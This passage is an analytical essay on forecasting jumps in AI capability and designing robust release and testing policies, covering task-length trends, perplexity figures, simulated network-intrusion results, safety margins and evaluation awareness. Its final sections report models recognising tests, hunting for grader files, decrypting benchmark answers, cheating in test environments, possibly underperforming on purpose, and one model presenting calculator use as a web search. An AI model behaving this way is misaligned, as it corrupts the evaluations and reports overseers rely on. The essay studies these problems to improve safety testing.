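nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's break was the same event arriving late, namely large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI's help with research. If nostalgebraist is right, each company gets one such increase in pace and then settles down. If METR is right, more increases should follow. A second break at a company that has already had one, without any new training method to explain it, would be good evidence for METR's explanation.

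The acceleration may also be narrower than a general index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML, which has been less of a target for such training. However, it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

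### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure that it had previously kept to itself. *Perplexity* describes how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next, and then:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

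Lower values are better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that companies should compare their models by this measure and base shared safety standards on it. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column below converts each figure into a typical probability, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability given to the correct token |
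|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% |

Nothing in these percentages would lead anyone to expect groundbreaking mathematics at 47%.

The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models has also fallen unevenly over time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Nine months at the new rate bring a fall of 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. This amounts to a jump of about four and a half years, although it came through several models.

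The fast stretch may have come from applying a backlog of research all at once. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and that around March 2026 it fixed the problem and applied two years of research together. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud similarly. gw treats this as the default explanation, and it fits the flat years before the break. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. If gw is right, the line should flatten again once the backlog is gone. Continued steep falls through 2027 would suggest a lasting change of pace.

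The break could also be partly an illusion. OpenAI took its test text from its own code and acknowledges that the sample was small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which may make the earlier and later figures hard to compare. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the way OpenAI measured progress produced the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

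Even an accurate perplexity series would miss much of what changed between 2023 and 2025. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model. The two predicted text about equally well, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own curve in response to OpenAI's, makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He writes that the measure can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not account for reinforcement learning. While OpenAI's perplexity barely changed, task length doubled every few months.

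### Breaking into simulated networks

The sharpest recent change is in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far an AI model can break into them on its own. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that takes human professionals about 20 hours. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. The average rose by about a fifth of the full attack, so progress looked more gradual when measured by steps completed than by attacks finished.

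The institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range's designers reviewed the network's security and planted no way in, so a model had to find one itself. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it could finish (an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth), and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

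The test conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, that no security team was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The public versions might well fail against a defended company. But these conditions don't explain the difference between the models, unless the head start helped only the stronger ones.

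The range alone cannot show how large the jump was. AI Impacts sets aside cases in which a measure rises from zero for the first time, because AI Impacts would have to count any such rise as infinitely many years of progress. Tests with more levels of difficulty are more informative. The security company Irregular gave the same two models several sets of hacking challenges, some of them on real software and hardware, and published the results in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

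| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (complete attacks) | 27% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra's success rates were about two to four times Sol's on everything below the elite level. But Sol was already succeeding about one time in six on FrontierCyber, and more than one time in four at complete attacks. On Zero Energy, the same improvement took the success rate from 0% to 100%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, so these scores can't show whether GPT-6 Astra was above the earlier trend or hacking ability had been improving this fast for some time.

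### Whether anyone predicted these changes

Forecasters have done reasonably well with broad measures. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest task length at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance of falling between 15 and 40 hours. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she thought this much too conservative. In November METR reported 27 hours, close to her original guess. Neither her January forecast nor her March view is exactly comparable with that figure, because METR had switched to harder tasks, on which the same model would probably score lower.

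Other jumps were expected but did not happen. Greenblatt had thought there was a reasonable case that AI would reach task lengths of eight hours by August 2025, because companies would do much more reinforcement learning and some very large training runs. Companies did both, but progress was only somewhat faster than before. A company that had reorganised its safety work around that jump would have prepared for something that did not happen.

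Predictions about single abilities have a worse record. The AI Security Institute knew the models and had designed the Zero Energy test itself, but it had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. When OpenAI published its perplexity figures, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. He made the same argument to Christiano about GPT-3, and so far the evidence favours him. The broad measures have been regular enough to forecast, apart from a few changes of pace, but nobody has shown that they can use such a forecast to predict when particular abilities will appear.

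OpenAI expects further transformative abilities to appear when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70. This is a weak test because almost any impressive result would count as a success. It would be much stronger if OpenAI named the abilities in advance and said how well it expected a model to perform them.

Better forecasts may be possible for attacks and other tasks that divide into steps. Forecasters could have used the institute's step counts on The Last Ones to predict that complete attacks were coming, much as they could have used rocket speeds to predict the intercontinental missile. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and a company that counted only finished attacks would have had no reason to expect the next model to get in every time.

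## What makes a policy hold up when the forecast is wrong

Forecasters can't yet tell a company when its models will gain a particular dangerous ability, but the company still has to write its release rules. Planners who deal with floods, droughts and climate change have long faced similar problems, which they call *deep uncertainty*. The American research organisation RAND has spent decades working on methods for handling it. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) uses the term for when people do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to consequences and how likely those consequences are.

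A *robust policy* gives acceptable results whichever forecast turns out to be true. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) summarises Robust Decision Making, RAND's method of looking for such policies. Analysts start with several candidate plans instead of a single best forecast. They simulate each plan in many possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, then improve the plan and simulate it again.

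*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early example, in which two researchers asked whether governments should add subsidies for clean technology to a carbon tax. They simulated 1,611 futures, so nobody had to agree on a forecast first. They found that the combination could beat the tax alone if buyers had different preferences and either the technology improved with wider use or people learned about it by adopting it.

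### Robust, cautious, flexible, or best on average

Suppose a company has a new model and does not know whether its capabilities are close to the trend or a jump above it. It could release the model quickly, withhold it until someone proves it safe, or give access in stages with strong containment. The table uses invented numbers to show the harm from each policy in arbitrary units, including the benefits people lose when the company withholds a useful model. *Regret* is how much more harm a policy causes in a given case than the best policy for that case.

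| Policy | Harm if smooth | Harm if abrupt | Regret if smooth | Regret if abrupt | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick release | 5 | 100 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Withhold until proven safe | 40 | 30 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Staged access with strong containment | 12 | 35 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

Staged access is the robust choice here, although it is not the best policy for either smooth or abrupt progress. Mogensen and Thorstad compare robust choice to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Staged access could win easily under that rule because believers in smooth progress and believers in jumps could both accept it, even though it would get no votes if everyone voted only for their favourite policy.

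The policy with the *best expected result* depends on the chance of a jump, p:

quick release: 5 + 95p

withhold: 40 − 10p

staged access: 12 + 23p

Staged access has the lowest expected harm when p, the chance of a jump, is between about 10% and 85%. Quick release is better below that range, and withholding is better above it. Two people who put p at 15% and 80% can therefore agree on staged access. Someone with good reason to trust a forecast of 2% would do better to release quickly.

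A *cautious policy* limits the worst outcome. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) cites a legal form of caution in the 1992 UN climate convention: where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone precautions. In the table, caution also favours staged access, because its worst outcome is 35 units of harm, compared with 40 for withholding. But if staged access did 45 units of harm in the abrupt case, a cautious company would withhold the model. It would accept 28 extra units of harm if progress was smooth to avoid 15 if it was abrupt, which reduces average harm only if the chance of abrupt progress is above 65%. The largest regret would still be smaller for staged access (15) than for withholding (35).

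A *flexible policy* changes as the company learns more. Economists call the benefit of choosing later, with better information, *option value*. Suppose the company can run a trial that adds 3 units of harm but shows whether the model is a jump, and then choose between quick release and withholding. If the trial is never wrong, total harm is 8 in the smooth case and 33 in the abrupt case, both lower than under staged access. At a one-in-five chance of a jump, expected harm falls from 16.6 to 13.

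But if the trial misses one jump in five, harm in the abrupt case rises to 47, and the largest regret is 17. To match staged access, the trial has to catch about 94% of jumps, and the company has to act every time. In *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019) likewise require any adaptive plan to have someone who detects the change and someone who acts on it. Such plans use *signposts*, the things to watch, and *triggers*, the levels at which to act.

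### How other numbers reverse the result

Staged access wins in the table because of the numbers chosen for it, and changing a single number can make another policy better.

| Change | What happens |
|---|---|
| A jump defeats the containment, so staged access does 90 units of harm instead of 35 | Withholding has the smallest largest regret, and staged access never has the lowest expected harm |
| Withholding costs 10 if progress is smooth, instead of 40 | Withholding beats staged access in both cases |
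| Quick release of a jump does 20 units of harm instead of 100 | Quick release is best in both cases |

The first change is the most worrying, because a company can test its containment only on models it already has. Anyone who recommends staged access as a robust policy is assuming that containment will also work on a much stronger model.

The result also depends on which alternatives are compared. Suppose the company could also have chosen not to train the model at all, with a harm of 60 if progress is smooth and 0 if it is abrupt. The largest regret of staged access then rises from 7 to 35, the same as for withholding, even though staged access is no more harmful than before. Staged access still has the lowest expected harm when the chance of a jump is between about 10% and 58%.

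A policy with a small regret can also have a terrible result. If 35 units stood for thousands of deaths, the policy would still be only 5 units worse than the best alternative. Mogensen and Thorstad argue against using regret to define what is good enough, which seems right for release decisions. A company should say in advance what level of harm it would accept, and look for new policies if all the ones it is considering exceed that level.

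Planning needs to account for more than two futures. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has drawn up scenarios for AI in 2030 that range from a plateau to acceleration. According to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), the OECD did not think the evidence could rule out any of them. The faster progress of 2026 makes a plateau look less likely, but jumps in progress can still vary in size.

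Judging a policy by the number of futures in which it succeeds raises a problem that Mogensen and Thorstad consider serious. If a planner lists five kinds of jump and one smooth case, a policy that works only against jumps succeeds in five futures out of six. Calling it robust for that reason treats the six futures as equally likely, so the planner has used probabilities after all. The planner might avoid this by counting sets of probabilities instead of futures, on the view that no single set is correct, but Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure this will persuade people. It is more honest to give the range of probabilities over which each policy does best, because readers can check whether their own estimate falls inside it.

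### Robust policies for AI

Two 2026 papers apply these ideas to AI, though neither simulates any policies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about when human-level AI will arrive, rather than how smoothly AI progresses. It separates investments that are useful on any timeline from strategies that suit only some timelines. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate models, systems for tracking progress, and forums for international coordination. Strict near-term safety requirements belong to the second group because they make sense only if dangerous AI is close.

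The policies in the first group do fairly little harm if the forecast turns out wrong, so they are easy to recommend. Release decisions are harder because the best choice under one kind of progress can be very harmful under the other. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge a version of this conflict. The common argument that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much can justify almost any amount of spending. Excessive rules also do harm that is hard to see, such as research that nobody attempts and small companies that cannot afford to comply. For dangerous capabilities, though, Sarma and colleagues recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines.

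They also suggest triggers for rethinking a strategy, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against making any response automatic. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none of them alone changed policy dramatically. When a milestone arrives, people argue about what it means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

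In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) calls for firmer commitments. AI companies already have internal triggers for stronger safeguards, but outsiders do not know what each company would do in a crisis. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers and government agencies state in advance what they will do if particular events occur. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act on its own trigger.

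The better approach depends partly on how much warning there is. Suppose the signpost is a model that can do 4-hour tasks and the danger begins at 16-hour tasks. If the trend in STEADY continues, the warning comes eight months before the danger, which is long enough to discuss what the milestone means. In FAST BUT EVEN it comes two months before, so a committee that needs three months to decide would be too late. In JUMP, the first model to pass 4 hours also reaches 16, so there is no warning. Prior commitments save time in FAST BUT EVEN, but in JUMP only safeguards that are already working can help.

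### Steps that cannot be undone

Quick release looks terrible in the abrupt case partly because the table is based on the assumption that the company cannot withdraw the model. If the company could withdraw it after a quarter of the harm had happened, the losses from quick release would be 5 in the smooth case and 25 in the abrupt case, better than both alternatives in each. An irreversible step deserves extra weight because it destroys option value, meaning that the company can no longer use what it learns afterwards.

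*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) simulates a simple version of this problem. A town gains from putting pollution into a lake, but beyond some unknown level, algae may choke the lake, perhaps permanently. The paper compares the policy with the best expected result, a precautionary policy, and three kinds of robust policy: giving up some performance to depend less on assumptions, aiming for acceptable results in many futures, and keeping options open. All three robust approaches led to similar choices. The paper concludes that robust policies may be preferable when uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough alternatives. If a company can only choose between full release and none, it may have no robust policy available.

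Economists have reached related conclusions about AI. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommend that a regulator choose between releasing a system immediately and testing it in a restricted trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that society should adopt a risky new technology gradually while learning about its dangers. In their model, faster improvement calls for slower adoption if the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. On that assumption, people should adopt new models more slowly in FAST BUT EVEN than in STEADY, even though neither scenario contains a jump.

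Delay can also cause irreversible losses. A patient who dies while a useful medical model awaits approval gains nothing from its later release, and a careful company that falls behind may never regain its influence over the industry. These losses belong in the table, and they may sometimes be large enough to justify releasing a model early. But a company that withholds a model can usually change its mind the next day, which it often cannot do after a release.

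*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies similar reasoning to US national strategy. It recommends avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and keeping as many long-term options as possible. The strategy does not try to win or slow a race to advanced AI.

### Policies that change the chance of a jump

The table also treats the chance of a jump as something we can't influence. In a post for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that this is a mistake when choosing a strategy. They write about fast and slow takeoff rather than jumps, but the same argument applies.

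Suppose a company can replace staged access with a new policy that does less harm in both cases, 10 instead of 12 if progress is smooth and 30 instead of 35 if it is abrupt. The new policy also raises the chance of a jump from 20% to 60%. Expected harm goes up:

staged access: 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 35 = 16.6

new policy: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22

Someone who assumed a jump was coming would prefer the new policy, and so would someone who assumed smooth progress. Comparing regrets within each case would not reveal the mistake either.

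Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example is AI modelled closely on the brain. Its workings would be hard to understand, so it would be a bad kind of AI to have in a fast takeoff. But that might also make it harder for the AI to improve itself quickly, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. They think a slow takeoff is so much safer that this could be a reason to prefer brain-like AI. The example is dated because companies built language models instead, and those are also hard to understand.

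Companies influence how abrupt progress is for users and regulators, because they decide which models to release and when. The technology may largely determine how abrupt the underlying research is, but companies may affect those jumps too. If OpenAI really did apply two years of pretraining research at once in early 2026, part of that jump came from the order in which the company did its work.

### Preparing mainly for the sudden case

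Cotton-Barratt and Ord also argue that safety researchers should concentrate on fast takeoffs. In a slow takeoff, the danger would become obvious, and society might do hundreds of times as much safety work as it had done before. Researchers would also know what kind of AI they were dealing with. In a fast takeoff, people would have to rely mostly on earlier work, so each extra piece of that work matters more.

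Suppose people would do 1,000 units of safety work by the end of a slow takeoff but only 10 by the end of a fast one, and that each doubling of the total helps equally. An extra unit would then do almost 100 times as much good in the fast case. Preparing for the fast case would be the better use of effort unless the probability of a fast takeoff was below about 1%.

That result depends on ten units of work being enough to make some difference. If the problem is too hard for ten units to help, an eleventh adds almost nothing. A commenter on the post raised this objection, and a reply accepted only a modest adjustment because nobody has strong evidence about how hard the problem is. The objection deserves somewhat more weight than the reply gave it when the work depends on details of the future system, since a jump could make those details irrelevant.

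The argument is much weaker for release rules than for research. Studying sudden jumps does a company's customers very little harm, but treating every model as a jump harms them each time. In the table, withholding five ordinary models in a row does 200 units of harm, compared with 60 for staged access. Mengesha notes that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax the rules, so the company might abandon its policy just before a real jump.

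Some preparations avoid this conflict. Sarma and colleagues observe that planning for difficult scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. Containment that can hold a much stronger model will also hold an ordinary one, and an emergency plan is little burden while nobody needs it. It therefore makes sense to aim research and emergency planning at abrupt progress, but to judge release rules by how they perform under both smooth and abrupt progress.

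### Four questions for any practice

1. *Does it need advance warning?* A practice that begins only after a signpost appears can work in STEADY and fail completely in JUMP. The relevant time is the whole delay between the first sign of danger and a working safeguard, including any time people spend arguing.

2. *What does it cost if progress is smooth?* A company pays this cost with every ordinary model, and competitors may gain from it. If the cost is high, the company may not keep the practice going long enough to benefit from it.

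3. *Can the company undo it?* Switching off an online service is easier than recovering weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Even a reversible step is safe only if someone notices the problem before most of the harm has happened.

4. *Does it make later jumps larger?* Keeping a model internal needs little advance warning, and the company can reverse the decision at any time. But the internal-public gap may grow in the meantime, making the eventual release a larger jump for everyone else. A pause can have a similar effect if chips and research ideas pile up while it lasts and the company uses them all at once when it ends.

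## How often to test and how much safety margin to leave

Companies test their models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, but the results soon go out of date because the next models will be stronger and users often get a model to do more than its testers did. If a company waits until a test shows a dangerous ability, its safeguards will probably come too late. It therefore needs a *safety margin*, which means strengthening its safeguards while its models are still some distance below the dangerous level. If the danger begins at 16-hour tasks, a company with a fourfold margin strengthens its safeguards as soon as a model can do 4-hour tasks.

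### How large the margin has to be

Suppose a model scores just below the level that triggers action, so the company carries on as before. By the next test its models will have improved, doubling in ability once for every doubling time that has passed. The score may also have been too low to begin with. Testers use the word *elicitation* for getting a model to show its full ability, for example by giving it better tools, clearer instructions or several attempts. The *elicitation factor* is how much better the model does with that help than it did in the test. The margin has to cover both the growth and the hidden ability:

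safety margin > 2^(time between tests / doubling time) × elicitation factor

With the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November, the rule gives:

| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Margin needed with an elicitation factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 2.7 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 4.8 times |

The factor of 1.5 is only an example. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

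Measurement errors multiply the margin in the same way. If a model's measured task length is 2.3 times too low, as ErnestScribbler found possible, the six-month margin rises from 4.8 to about 11. The rule also assumes that the company acts as soon as it sees the result. If new safeguards take two months to build, and the company keeps training and using stronger models meanwhile, the margin must cover eight months instead of six, which alone raises it from 4.8 to 7.

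The pace of progress is also uncertain. According to Mowshowitz's summary of METR's findings, capabilities at Anthropic are advancing between 1.3 and 3 times as fast as they did before October 2025. If the growth of task length sped up in proportion, a testing interval that used to contain one doubling of task length would now contain between 1.3 and 3. Task length would then grow by a factor of about 2.5 to 8 between tests, instead of 2.

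### A fourfold margin in the three cases

Suppose a company tests every four months with a fourfold margin, and the danger begins at 16-hour tasks.

| Case | Largest growth between tests | Margin needed with an elicitation factor of 1.5 | Is fourfold enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEADY | 2 times | 3 times | yes |
| JUMP | 8 times | 12 times | no |
| FAST BUT EVEN | 16 times | 24 times | no |

In STEADY, the company finds a 4-hour model at month 8 and starts strengthening its safeguards, eight months before the trend reaches 16 hours. In JUMP, it finds a 2-hour model at month 4, sees no reason to act, and has a 16-hour model at the next test. In FAST BUT EVEN, it goes from a 1-hour model to a 16-hour model between one test and the next.

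More frequent testing solves the problem in FAST BUT EVEN. With an elicitation factor of 1.5, a fourfold margin covers about 1.4 doublings, so the company has to test at least every six weeks. At today's pace, the same margin would allow about five months between tests. In JUMP, more frequent tests of finished models don't help, because no finished model falls between 2 and 16 hours.

A wider margin would help in JUMP. With a margin of just over twelvefold, the company would act on any model that can do tasks of about 80 minutes, so the 2-hour model would give it four months to prepare. In STEADY, the company would strengthen its safeguards twelve months before the danger instead of eight. That seems an acceptable drawback, but the next jump may be more than eightfold. At the top of METR's range, Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks thirteen times as long as its predecessor could.

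### Testing by the calendar, by computing power or during training

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, used to set a retesting schedule. The blog post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes two versions. The 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), including during training, and every three months. The 2024 policy required them after a fourfold rise or six months of improvements made after the main training run.

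Anthropic explained that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that a longer interval would avoid rushed elicitation. At the pace of 2024, when task length doubled about every six months, the longer interval also raised the growth in task length between tests from 1.4 times to 2 times. It was worthwhile only if more careful testing divided the elicitation factor by at least 1.4, for example by lowering it from 2.1 to 1.5. At today's pace, more careful testing would have to divide the factor by 1.8.

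The original policy also called for tests to give warning while the danger was still a sixfold rise in effective compute away. Testing after every fourfold rise left a factor of 1.5 of this buffer for everything else. Anthropic later admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer, and that it could not predict one with confidence using its techniques. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, so the schedule openly depended on smooth progress. Anthropic added that it might need numerical predictions in future.

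Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. For an internal model, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of recognising that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

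The separate analyses help when progress is abrupt, because a large enough jump triggers one whatever the date. But Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and the 30 days begin only when it concludes that a jump qualifies. In FAST BUT EVEN, 30 days is long enough for a full doubling.

A testing schedule based on effective compute adjusts to the pace of progress, unlike a calendar-based one. In the new policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, or 81-fold if progress doubles in speed. A fourfold rise would then take 7.6 months at the normal pace and 3.8 months at the faster one, so the company would test twice as often.

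However, a model can improve a lot without much more computing power. Users may build better tools for it, or the company may find a better way to train it after the main run, as OpenAI did with o3. A calendar trigger would eventually catch such improvements, so it makes sense to use both triggers and test at whichever comes first.

A company can also test *checkpoints*, the saved states of a model during training. This is the only one of the three methods that might make JUMP more gradual. If the 16-hour model first reached 4 and then 8 hours, the company could pause training and prepare. An unfinished model's abilities are harder to elicit, though, so its scores need a larger elicitation factor. The decisive ability may also appear only at the end, when the company trains the model to use tools or to reason at length. Full tests of every checkpoint would be slow, so a company could run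 quick tests on all of them and full tests whenever a quick test's score rises unexpectedly.

### Predicting abilities before the model exists

Companies would need smaller margins if they could predict what the next model will be able to do. Snell and colleagues could predict some abilities over a fourfold increase in computing power. That is about one test interval under Anthropic's old rule, and less than the rule's sixfold buffer. Forecasters have also predicted broad measures better than single dangerous abilities. Such predictions could help a company plan its next round of tests, but they don't justify skipping one.

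Predictions of how a finished model will behave are better. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations with an older model, replacing the older model's answer with one written by the new model, and counting how often the new model misbehaves. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI recorded predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Across several GPT-5 models, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so if a model misbehaved in 10 of every 100,000 messages, OpenAI might have predicted 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

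The method also works to some extent for AI agents, which act through software tools rather than only answering questions. OpenAI used 120,000 internal work sessions with GPT-5.4 to simulate GPT-5.5 doing the same work, with another AI model standing in for the tools. The method correctly identified misbehaviour in an earlier model that OpenAI had not specifically looked for. That model used a browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search.

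But the method needs a finished model, and it cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000, so it would probably miss a catastrophic answer that occurs once in ten million. It also assumes that people will ask the new model for roughly what they asked the old one. OpenAI found that imperfect simulation caused much of the method's error so far, but all its data came from models in one series. After a jump in capability, people would probably start giving the model work that no earlier model could do, and the old conversations would contain nothing like it.

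### Tests that have become too easy

A test is *saturated* when models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. The margin rule needs an upper limit on what a model can do, but a saturated test gives only a lower limit. If the hardest task in a test takes people eight hours, a model that can do 16-hour tasks and one that can do 100-hour tasks may both get full marks.

This has already happened with tests of AI research ability. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model beat the best human results on every task in the company's automated research tests. In one task, models had to make a piece of code run faster. Claude Opus 4.5 made it 252 times faster, Opus 4.6 190 times and Mythos Preview 399 times. Opus 4.6 was generally stronger than Opus 4.5, so the task did not rank the two reliably. Anthropic concluded that Mythos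 Preview could not replace its researchers, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

Once tests stop giving an upper limit on a model's abilities, the company has to rely on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic said that ruling out dangerous research ability in Opus 4.6 had required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A company can also discount a high score because the test is saturated. In a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 trained to refuse nothing scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its danger thresholds. Anthropic noted that the test appeared saturated and was only a simulation. Those caveats may well be right, but a high score doesn't really work as a trigger if the company can explain it away afterwards. The company should retire a saturated test or decide in advance what a high score will mean.

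Tests can also be too hard, because a score of zero, like GPT-5.6 Sol's on Zero Energy, does not show how close a model is to succeeding. A company worried about jumps needs tests with many levels, including some far beyond its current models, so that a much stronger model would still get a meaningful score. It also has to build them early, because at today's pace models become about 1.8 times as capable while a company spends three months writing a harder test.

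### Models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 mentioned being in a test in 1–2% of cases, compared with 20.6% for later experimental models. Some models searched their test environment for the grading program's file. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

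The trend is not steady, at least in what models write. Forkast reported that the testing organisation Apollo Research found such remarks in 43% of samples from a GPT-5.5 checkpoint but only 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic looks for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found awareness shaped a choice in 43% of test conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot tell how far to correct the test results.

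Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models they studied at OpenAI did worse in tests than in comparable real work. One might expect the reverse, and Hobbhahn described experiments that fit that expectation, in which removing a model's awareness of being tested made it do more covert harm. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially if the explanation was correct and worsened them if it was wrong.

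A small experiment on Anthropic's models seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), the test environment gave models an easy opportunity to cheat. Adding a line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The line also hinted at what the test measured, so the result may still agree with Hsu and Arnesen. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and they come from a single environment. But they suggest that a model's response to tests can change sharply from one version to the next, even if its other abilities improve smoothly.

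A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort measurements of its ability as well as its behaviour. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model recognised a web-search test and decrypted the answers. That made its score too high, which is the safer kind of error in a test for dangerous abilities. If a model recognised a test of that kind and deliberately did badly, the elicitation factor would increase, possibly by a lot, and the company might not know.

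Testers have partial remedies. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how easily models recognise a particular test, so that testers can replace the obvious ones. Simulating deployment also makes tests harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of OpenAI's simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly 100% of traditional tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Outside testers usually lack the access to do this. The same paper reports that one outside evaluator refused to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

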